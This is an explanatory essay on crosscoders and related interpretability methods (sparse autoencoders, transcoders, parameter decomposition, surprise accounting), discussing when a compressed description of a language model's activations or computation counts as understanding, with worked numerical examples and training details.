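# Crosscoders as compressed descriptions of large language models

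## Background: features, sparse dictionaries and the idea of a short description

A crosscoder is a tool for describing what happens inside a large language model. It is a sparse dictionary, meaning a learned list of concepts of which only a few apply to any one piece of text. A single crosscoder covers several layers of a model, or several models, so a concept that appears in more than one of them needs only one entry. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic. Crosscoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it computes its outputs, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the outputs.

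### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most modern language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

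Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

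Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ does this (leaving out a rescaling step):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector at any layer is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output to it.

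Layers only add to the stream, so information persists. If layer 5 detects that a text is in French, that information is still in the stream at layer 20 unless a layer in between removes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model there are about 100 neurons below for every dimension of the stream, and another 100 above.

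### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to study such a network is to record what each neuron responds to. This sometimes works, as with neurons in image models that respond to curves and very little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

They have therefore moved to a different unit, the feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the space of activations (the numbers a model computes while processing an input) that correlates with some concept and changes the model's behaviour accordingly when someone turns it up or down. In most work the structure is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons or coordinates of the stream. The feature's strength on a token is how far the activations extend in that direction.

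The leading explanation for why concepts are stored in mixtures is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold more if they are allowed to overlap.

The smallest clear case has three features in two dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents them as arrows of length 1 at 120° to one another. The dot product of any two arrows, which measures their overlap, is $-\tfrac12$. To store a set of features, we multiply each arrow by its feature's strength and add the results. To read them back, we take the dot product of the sum with each arrow and apply ReLU.

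If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the original strengths are recovered exactly. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so both features come back at half strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the stored vector is zero. The stored vector is also zero when no feature is active, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from it.

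How well this works depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is independently active on one token in a hundred, then at least one is active on about 3% of tokens and two or more on about 0.03%, so the reading is exact on roughly 99% of the tokens where any feature is active. If each is instead active half the time, the reading fails on half of all tokens. A real layer has far more dimensions, so the arrows can be nearly at right angles, and several features can be active at once while disturbing each other only a little.

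In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks, at least very small ones, find this solution in training. They trained networks to compress artificial features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features (20 features into 5 dimensions, for instance) and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the networks kept the 5 most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. A purely linear network never did so, however rare the features were, because it has no ReLU to filter out the interference.

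Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and polysemantic neurons alone don't establish it. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features at right angles in a plane, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both features by 45° makes each neuron respond to both, but the features remain at right angles, and there are still no more features than neurons. Whether or not superposition occurs, the practical lesson is to look for directions instead of neurons.

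### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a long list, finding that list is a problem called sparse coding or dictionary learning, which researchers in neuroscience and signal processing have studied for decades. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the version that scales to language models. It is a small network trained on activations from one place in the larger model, usually the residual stream at one layer, and it processes each token in three steps.

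1. **Encode.** Multiply the activation vector $h$ by a matrix and add a constant vector, to get one score for each feature in the dictionary. The dictionary is several times larger than the layer. For the middle layers of a model, four to eight times is standard, so a stream of 1,000 dimensions would get 4,000 to 8,000 features.
2. **Keep a few.** Set most of the scores to zero. The original design uses ReLU, which removes the negative scores, and relies on training to make most scores negative. A later design, the top-k SAE, keeps the $k$ largest scores and drops the others, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.
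3. **Decode.** Each feature has its own direction. Multiply the direction of every surviving feature by its score, add them together with another constant vector, and the result $\hat h$ should be close to $h$.

In symbols, with $\sigma$ for the second step:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

A sparse dictionary can be judged by two numbers, L0 and reconstruction error. L0 is the number of features active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. Reconstruction error is the difference between the activations $h$ and the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat h$, most simply measured as the squared distance between them. A more demanding check is to replace $h$ with $\hat h$ in the model and measure how much worse the model's predictions get.

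The two numbers pull against each other, and quoting one without the other tells a reader very little. With no limit on L0 an SAE can copy its input and separate nothing. With an L0 of 1 it has to describe every token by a single concept. Training in the original design settles the matter by minimising a weighted sum,

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the total strength of the active features and the experimenter picks $\lambda$. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

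The aim is to limit the number of active features, but that number changes only in jumps, so gradient descent, the step-by-step method of training, has no slope to follow. The penalty is therefore applied to the features' total strength instead. An SAE could lower this penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction correspondingly long, so designers usually fix the directions at length 1. Even then, the penalty tends to make features register more weakly than they should, a problem that top-k SAEs avoid.

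The training objective does not refer to concepts, so researchers have to label the features afterwards, typically by collecting the passages on which a feature is strongest and looking for what they have in common. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match, with the frequent and clear ones matching most reliably. So it is safer to treat an SAE as one workable way of dividing up the activations than as the model's own vocabulary.

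### From activations to computation

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how it got there. SAEs trained just before and just after an MLP layer could show that "Paris" was active before the layer and "France" after it, but not how the first led to the second. The layer has thousands of neurons, and how much any of them responds to "Paris" depends on what else is active.

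The transcoder addresses this by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, using the same steps as an SAE: encode, keep a few features, and decode. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) presents it as a new tool for circuit analysis. A transcoder can stand in for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only describes activations. Its only nonlinear step is computing which features are active and how strongly.

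That makes influence easy to calculate. Suppose an earlier feature is active at strength 3, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the direction that a later transcoder feature reads. Then the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later one's score by the direct route through the residual stream. Repeating this calculation for every active earlier feature shows where the score came from. The calculation covers only MLP layers, so attention, which carries information between tokens, needs separate treatment.

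Features joined in this way form a circuit. In general, a circuit is a part of the model's computation drawn as a graph. Its nodes are features or whole components, such as attention heads, and its arrows show which nodes feed into which. The arrows are meant to show causal effects, so the proper way to test one is to intervene by suppressing the first feature in the running model and checking whether the second weakens.

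### Three concepts, thirteen features

Dictionaries that each cover one layer tend to repeat one another's entries, because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. A concept that appears at one layer is still there at the next, where a separately trained SAE learns a new entry for it.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. Two concepts are in the residual stream at some layer $L$. The MLP layers at $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third, and all three are still present at $L+4$. The first concept might be "this is a question", the second "this is about medicine" and the third "someone wants medical advice".

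| Layer | Concepts present | SAE features at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 1, 2 | 2 |
| $L+1$ | 1, 2 | 2 |
| $L+2$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| $L+3$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| $L+4$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Total | 3 concepts | 13 |

The circuit grows in the same way. Connecting each feature to its own copy one layer up takes ten arrows, which show only that a concept is still present. Four more arrows show concepts 1 and 2 producing concept 3, two at each of the two layers where this happens. An ideal crosscoder would have three features, and the interesting part of the graph would be concepts 1 and 2 producing concept 3.

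Separately trained SAEs differ by chance in how they divide activations into features, which makes it hard to match up the copies of a feature afterwards, so a crosscoder merges them during training. Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, explains the method in an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. A researcher joins the residual stream vectors from all the layers end to end into one long vector, then trains an SAE on it.

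Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that merging features probably gives a causal description that differs from the causal process in the model. Suppose the layer at $L+1$ erased concept 1 and rewrote it in a different direction. The three-feature description would leave out that computation.

This example has led to a larger claim, starting with the note by Lindsey and colleagues, that a dictionary listing each concept once can serve as a short description of what happens inside a whole model. Gross and his collaborator Rajashree Agrawal add a standard for judging such descriptions. As Gross explained to Filan, people understand a model to the extent that they can compress an account of what it does without losing accuracy, and the length of a mathematical proof can measure their progress.

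## What to compress, and what a short description must achieve

By Gross's standard, people understand a model to the extent that they can compress an account of it, but this leaves open what the account should cover. A researcher could compress the model's activations, its weights, or its computation. The weights are the fixed numbers that the model learned in training and uses to turn one layer's activations into the next. The computation is the series of steps by which the model gets from a particular input to its output.

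A description can achieve one of these goals without achieving another. An SAE gives a shorter description of the activations but not of the computation that produces them. A zip file shortens the weights, but anyone who wants to follow how the model processes a sentence has to unzip it and go through all the original arithmetic.

### A larger dictionary can give a shorter trace

Gross disagreed with Filan's suggestion that a crosscoder is much smaller than the network it describes. A crosscoder usually has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so in one sense a sparse dictionary decompresses the network. But it can shorten the computational trace, the record of what the model computes on each input.

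In an invented example, a layer reads and writes vectors of 1,000 numbers and has 1,000 units, all active on every token. A dictionary of 10,000 units replaces it, with 20 active on any one token. In both, each unit has 1,000 weights for reading and 1,000 for writing.

| | Original layer | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Weights | 2 million | 20 million |
| Units active on a token | 1,000 | 20 |
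| Multiplications to turn active units into an output | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Pairs of active units that might interact | 499,500 | 190 |

The dictionary is ten times the size of the layer, but it records each token with 20 names and 20 strengths instead of the layer's 1,000 strengths. Its weights, which are written out only once, take 18 million more numbers than the layer's, while each token's record takes 960 fewer. The dictionary therefore gives the shorter total description after about 19,000 tokens, or a few dozen pages of text. The drop in pairs may matter even more to someone trying to follow the computation, who could conceivably check 190 possible interactions but not half a million.

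Finding which 20 units are active requires computing a score for all 10,000, which takes 10 million multiplications, while running the whole original layer takes 2 million. So the dictionary is a slow way to run the model, and it shortens the trace only for a reader who already has the list of active features. Gross accepts this because he counts only the time needed to check an explanation and ignores the time needed to find it.

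Moving from describing activations to describing computation also brings a greater risk of being misled, as Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic. If a dictionary only describes activations, and its features are clear and reconstruct the activations well, it may be awkward to work with but it won't mislead anyone about what the activations contain. A transcoder stands in for a layer's computation, so it can produce the right outputs by the wrong method, much as two different sorting algorithms can return the same list. Olah admits that he underestimated the importance of this change when transcoders appeared in 2024.

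### Splitting up the weights

The main rival to sparse dictionaries avoids stand-ins altogether. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, keep the model's own weights and look for a way to divide them into parts. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

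Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes another, $U_c$. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with $V_c$ and adds $U_c$, scaled by the result, to the output. For example, a piece might read a direction that means "there is an open bracket" and write one that means "expect a closing bracket". In a text without brackets, the dot product would be about zero, so deleting the piece would change almost nothing. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which lets the pieces handle features in superposition.

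Training looks for pieces of which the model needs only a few at a time:

1. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every piece an importance on each token, from 0 (safe to delete here) to 1 (needed here).
2. The method weakens the pieces. It can multiply a piece of importance $g$ by any number between $g$ and 1, so a needed piece stays as it is, while an unneeded one may vanish, stay, or end up anywhere in between. The remainder $\Delta$ always counts as unneeded.
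3. The model runs with the altered weights, and the method measures how far its output probabilities have moved.
4. The method adjusts the pieces and the importances to keep that movement small and the importances low. Extra penalties discourage a large remainder and pieces that the model needs often.

Some of the weakenings in step 2 are random, and others come from an adversary, a search for the combination that does the most damage. This makes the test much stricter than deleting all the unneeded pieces at once. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, deleting both changes nothing, so a laxer test would count both as unneeded. VPD has to count both as needed, because deleting only one changes the output.

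The penalty on frequent use addresses a different problem. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces had two unrelated functions, one when the dot product was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The penalty favors splitting these functions between separate pieces.

They applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and allowed 38,912 pieces across its 24 attention and MLP matrices. After training, only about 10,000 were in use. The model needed an average of 205 per token, or about 2% of those in use.

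Those 205 pieces reproduce the model only roughly. The original's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is 2.71. With every piece on and only the remainder missing, the error is 2.72. With only the needed pieces on, it is 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. For comparison, an SAE with 16 million features that replaced just one layer of GPT-4 recovered only 10% by the same measure.

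The damage is worse when an adversarial search chooses which supposedly unneeded pieces to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the output probabilities as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so removing some combinations of these pieces still wrecks the output.

At a given level of sparsity, VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in their usual way. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train layer by layer, and VPD's advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues gave both methods the same objectives. VPD's pieces and the transcoder features were about equally easy to interpret.

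The more convincing difference is how the number of parts in use grows with the number available. Larger transcoders tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features in use rises roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of parts available to VPD eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. It stayed stable because of the adversary. If VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies, the adversary could switch the unused copies back on and make the output far too strong.

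VPD can also split attention into pieces, which ordinary transcoders don't do. In one layer, a single pair of these pieces made the model attend to recent tokens through several attention heads. Someone studying the heads one by one could easily miss this.

Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a short description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy" for a short description of the computation. This is because some of the model's steps are nonlinear. Suppose one piece sends 2 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −1. Separately, they would make the neuron output 2 and 0, which add up to 2, but together they make it output 1. Neither a list of the pieces in use nor a diagram of which pieces influence which includes this interaction, so nobody could compute the model's output from such a diagram without going back to the model.

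### Parts, meanings and the cost of explaining them

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of a short description of the computation itself. The definition uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose, and separates a model's syntax (a diagram of parts and the wires between them) from its semantics (the function each part computes). An interpretation explains the parts in terms a person can follow.

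They require two routes to an explanation to agree. One starts from the part's place in the diagram, and the other from what the part does. If $[\![f]\!]$ is the function that part $f$ computes, the condition is

$$I_S(f) = I_C([\![f]\!])$$

where $I_S$ explains parts and $I_C$ explains functions. Suppose a researcher labels a part "detects French" and it turns out to respond to accented letters in any language. Then the two explanations differ and the interpretation is invalid.

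Agreement alone is too easy, since "a mathematical function" is a correct explanation of every part. So Gauderis and colleagues add that someone must be able to rebuild each part's function from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance. Among the interpretations that meet this standard they prefer the shortest, and they count three costs:

$$L = \underbrace{L(D)}_{\text{wiring}} + \underbrace{\sum_f L([\![f]\!])}_{\text{parts}} + \underbrace{L^{\mathrm{int}}}_{\text{explaining the parts}}$$

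Reducing one of these lengths can increase another. Cutting a model into smaller parts makes each part simpler but adds wiring. It can also produce parts that are simple to write down but hard to explain. Suppose a new division saves 1,000 bits on wiring and parts. The explanation as a whole gets shorter if the new parts take 400 more bits to explain, but longer if they take 1,500 more, even though the description of the model has shrunk.

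The weak point is that nobody knows how to measure how hard the parts are to explain, which depends on who is listening. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression is certain to help if the code gives shorter descriptions to the models that are easier to interpret, but to choose such a code we'd already need to know which models those are. They support the choice with a conjecture, explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, roughly because it exploits the same regularities that they do. The conjecture is reasonable, and researchers who compress models often do find readable parts, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

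### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) offers a way to keep score without measuring how hard the parts are to explain. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. Its method measures the length of an explanation and the amount left unexplained in the same unit, bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

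The surprise of the explanation is the number of things that had to "just work out" for it to hold. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The same inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs, and the task is to explain why.

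| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE output is treated as the result of a fair coin flip, which takes 1 bit per input to describe. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces this to $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 0.415 bits per input. Adding the pattern of NOT gates raises the probability of TRUE to 78%, because it makes the two halves of the circuit disagree slightly more often than chance. Adding the pattern of AND and OR gates completes the explanation by showing that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top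 half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves 15.08, so at that point it looks almost worthless. But the last 7 bits remove the remaining surprise only because the NOT gates are already in place. A researcher who kept only the discoveries that immediately saved more bits than they used could easily have stopped too early. I expect the same problem in real networks, where a complete explanation would have many more steps.

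The totals also depend on which alternatives we consider. Specifying the final OR gate takes 1 bit only if the one other possibility was an AND gate, and it would take more if there were more types of gate. The choice of alternatives hardly matters for a small circuit, but a language model has no obvious set of alternatives to compare it with.

### When a short description counts as understanding

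Philosophers disagree about whether compression is the same thing as understanding. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that it is, and that a person understands something better if they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. He describes a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole soundness proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. A logician remembers a few main ideas and rebuilds the rest from them.

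Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, reply that a compression can capture the wrong regularities. Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws by finding regularities in how the planets move. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by copying them in shorthand, but that would have exploited only regularities in the notation, and the stenographer would have been no better at predicting where Venus would be next. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "shadow" of understanding because someone with a good model of a subject doesn't need to store what the model lets them predict.

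Wilkenfeld agrees that not every compression is good enough, and limits his account to the kinds that people can use in their heads. So both sides need a way to tell good compressions from bad ones. For neural networks, five tests seem reasonable, and three easy ways of compressing a model show why one test isn't enough. A distilled model here is a small network trained to copy the outputs of a large one.

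| Test | Zip file of the weights | Lookup table of inputs and outputs | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Yes | Only on listed inputs | Nearly |
| Same intermediate steps | Yes, once unzipped | No | Not necessarily |
| Right under intervention and on unfamiliar inputs | Yes, once unzipped | No | Not necessarily |
| Parts a person can read | No | Single rows only | No |
| Accounts for what is left over | Nothing is left over | No | Only if someone measures it |

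Accuracy on the outputs is the easiest to check, because we can run the description in place of the model and compare the results. A lookup table is perfectly accurate on every input it lists, but it can't list many. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion two-token texts.

A description can match a model's outputs without matching the steps that produce them. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly decomposition. For each text in the training data, it has one set of weights that gives the model's output on that text and is declared the only part needed there. The decomposition is perfectly accurate and uses one part at a time, but it can be built without looking inside the model. It would fail their adversarial test, because switching on the parts for other texts would ruin the output.

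In a less extreme, real case, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of pieces that would make their model predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". Fourteen pieces were enough with everything else switched off, but the prediction failed completely when the adversary could switch other pieces partly back on. The 14 pieces include some of the main pathways, but they are a very incomplete account of how the model makes this prediction.

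A lookup table may, however, be the right description of a part of a model that has memorised a list of facts. ARC's rule is that a lookup table is good enough when no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

It is also hard to say what counts as the same step. Gauderis and colleagues start from a definition under which an explanation's intermediate values should match the model's activations at each layer. But they point out that the division into layers is partly arbitrary, since a network can often spread one operation over several layers or combine several operations in one. A crosscoder ignores some of these boundaries by design, which matters only if the layers it merges changed the concept.

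Predictions about new situations are a stronger test, because a description can't pass by fitting the data it came from. Queloz and Beckmann list handling hard cases and answering "what if" questions among the main signs that a person understands something. Researchers can test "what if" predictions about a language model directly by changing part of the model and checking whether the result matches.

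Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons. They found a piece that was active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o". As they intended, the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They then compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra weights. LoRA with 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit in the surrounding text but more elsewhere.

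So the edit wasn't the best way to change the model, and fine-tuning gives control without any explanation. The researchers could work out in advance which numbers to change, and that counts in favour of the description. But they say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces that dealt only with emoticons.

Bushnaq and colleagues think it would be too strict to require a description to hold under every intervention, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from circuits that barely affect the output. They suggest testing the changes that people are likely to make in practice. That is sensible for someone who wants to edit a model, but it offers little reassurance about combinations of changes that nobody thought to try.

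A description can be short and still hard to read. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Jean Nicod derived standard propositional logic from a single axiom with a single operator, "not both", written $\uparrow$. This is about as short as a set of basic principles can get, but it is very hard to use. Even "A or B" becomes $(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B)$. Part of the problem is that a smaller vocabulary makes statements longer, so a measure of length that counted both would capture some of the difficulty.

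Not everyone accepts this test. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) treats explanations of networks as formal objects that people need not understand as a whole, even if a person could check each deduction. Such explanations may be enough for some purposes, such as flagging inputs that a model handles by an unusual mechanism. But it would be odd to say that people understand a model because they have an explanation that none of them can follow.

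Olah's distinction between mechanistic faithfulness and simplicity helps to rank the tests. Faithfulness is whether a dictionary captures the model's real mechanisms, and simplicity is whether it captures them in the cleanest way. A dictionary might use many separate features to approximate something that varies continuously in the model. That makes the work slower, but what researchers learn is still true. An unfaithful dictionary can leave them believing things that are false. Olah worries more about faithfulness, which seems right, because researchers can improve a clumsy description if it gets the steps right, but an unfaithful one, however neat, may fail on inputs that nobody has tested.

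Any readable description will leave something out. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says of theories in general that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world. The last test is therefore whether researchers say how much is missing. "The final gate is an OR" is true, readable and one bit long, and it would look like an excellent explanation of ARC's circuit if researchers didn't report that it leaves 106 bits unexplained.

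An average can also hide where a distilled model fails. If the model agrees with the original on 99.9% of tokens, the remaining 0.1% could be harmless errors scattered across all kinds of text, or it could be every token of some rare kind of text that the distilled model never learned to handle.

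## Training one sparse dictionary on all layers of a model

A basic crosscoder compresses a model's activations, not its weights or its computation. Training one is much like training an SAE, except that the encoder reads several layers at once and the decoder reconstructs all of them. Lindsey and colleagues first rescale each layer's activations separately so that every layer contributes about equally to the training error, regardless of how large its activations are.

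### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For one token, let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$. The crosscoder turns these vectors into a single list of feature strengths, $z$, and rebuilds every layer from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

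The encoder matrix $W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives each feature a score from layer $\ell$. The crosscoder sums a feature's scores across all layers, adds a constant from $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and applies ReLU. The result, $z_i$, is the strength of feature $i$, which is the same for every layer. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $d_i^\ell$, is the feature's direction at layer $\ell$, and the length of this column is the decoder norm. Each layer also has a constant vector, $b^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}}$.

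Suppose three layers give a "French text" feature scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0, and its constant is −0.3. These add up to a strength of 2. If the feature's decoder norms are 0, 1 and 1.5, it adds nothing to the first layer's reconstruction, a vector of length 2 to the second's and a vector of length 3 to the third's. The crosscoder records the concept once for each token, and the decoder norms show how strongly it contributes to each layer.

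*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which connects crosscoders to mathematical proofs about models, sets the decoder's constant vectors to zero to avoid assigning them to particular features.

Training minimises this loss:

$$\sum_\ell \|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|_2$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of its decoder norms. As in an SAE, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

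SAE designers usually fix every decoder direction at length 1, but this wouldn't work for a crosscoder, because its decoder norms have to vary from layer to layer. The crosscoder's penalty instead multiplies each feature's strength by its decoder norms, so training can't lower the penalty by halving a feature's strength and doubling the lengths of its directions.

### Adding up the norms

It might seem more natural to join a feature's directions from all the layers into one long vector and use the length of that. The overall norm is then $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|_2^2}$, and it gives quite different costs from the sum. These are the costs for a feature of strength 1 in a crosscoder with four layers, leaving out $\lambda$:

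| Decoder norms in the four layers | Sum of norms | Overall norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.732 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.735 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |

If four SAEs each had their own copy of the last feature, their penalties would total 4. A crosscoder penalized by the sum of its per-layer norms also has a penalty of 4, so its loss is comparable with theirs. With the overall norm, its penalty is only 2, and its loss would look better than the SAEs' even if it described every layer only as well as they did.

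In the two middle rows, giving a feature a faint trace in a fourth layer raises the penalty by 0.1 under the sum but by only 0.003 under the overall norm. The sum therefore pushes faint traces towards zero, which helps bring out features specific to particular layers, while the overall norm favours features that spread across all layers.

The incentive to merge comes from the dictionary's limited size, since one entry that covers four layers leaves three other entries free for different concepts. The sum doesn't reward merging directly.

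Lindsey and colleagues use the sum in all their experiments, but they say the overall norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model. The overall norm may therefore be the better choice for someone who only wants a short description of the whole model.

### Limiting the number of active features

Penalising total strength, known as the L1 method, makes features register more weakly than they should in crosscoders, as it does in SAEs. Crosscoders can also use other methods, such as top-k, according to a later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. With top-k, the experimenter sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a value of $\lambda$ that produces it.

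Ordinary top-k keeps the same number of features on every token, although some tokens carry much more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch instead. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ highest scores, so the number of features can vary from token to token.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and the batch has two tokens. The feature scores are 9, 7 and 6 on one token and 3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the other. Top-k keeps the two highest scores on each token, which are 9, 7, 3 and 0.5. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores in the whole batch, which are 9, 7, 6 and 3, so it replaces the feature scoring 0.5, which hardly mattered, with the more important one scoring 6.

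The drawback is that a token's features now depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues avoid this after training by switching to a fixed threshold. They average the lowest surviving score from each of several batches and set every score below that average to zero.

Both methods can also leave dead features, which are never selected and so never improve. To revive them, a small extra term in the loss trains them to reconstruct whatever the active features missed.

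Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small and one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 32 active features per token, it reconstructed the activations more accurately than top-k and degraded the model's predictions less. It used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active features were the marker that starts each text, which carries little information.

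The comparison with JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, was less clear. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better and did less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma, it reconstructed the activations better at every setting but did less damage to the predictions only at the sparsest setting, 16 active features. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test how readable the features were.

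A crosscoder that uses top-k or BatchTopK needs no penalty on feature activations and decoder norms, so there is no need to choose between summing the decoder norms across layers and taking one norm over all layers. But dropping the penalty also removes the pressure that pushes a feature's small decoder norms to zero.

### Which layers a feature can read

In the basic crosscoder, a feature's contribution to layer 2 can depend on what the model computed at layer 17. This does no harm in a summary of the activations, but nothing at layer 17 can have caused what happened at layer 2 on the same token. Lindsey and colleagues call this design acausal, and they describe several others that restrict what a feature can read or rebuild:

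| Variant | A feature reads | It helps rebuild | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All the layers | The same layers | Summarising activations |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones | Simplifying circuits |
| Strictly causal, such as a cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | Standing in for MLP layers |
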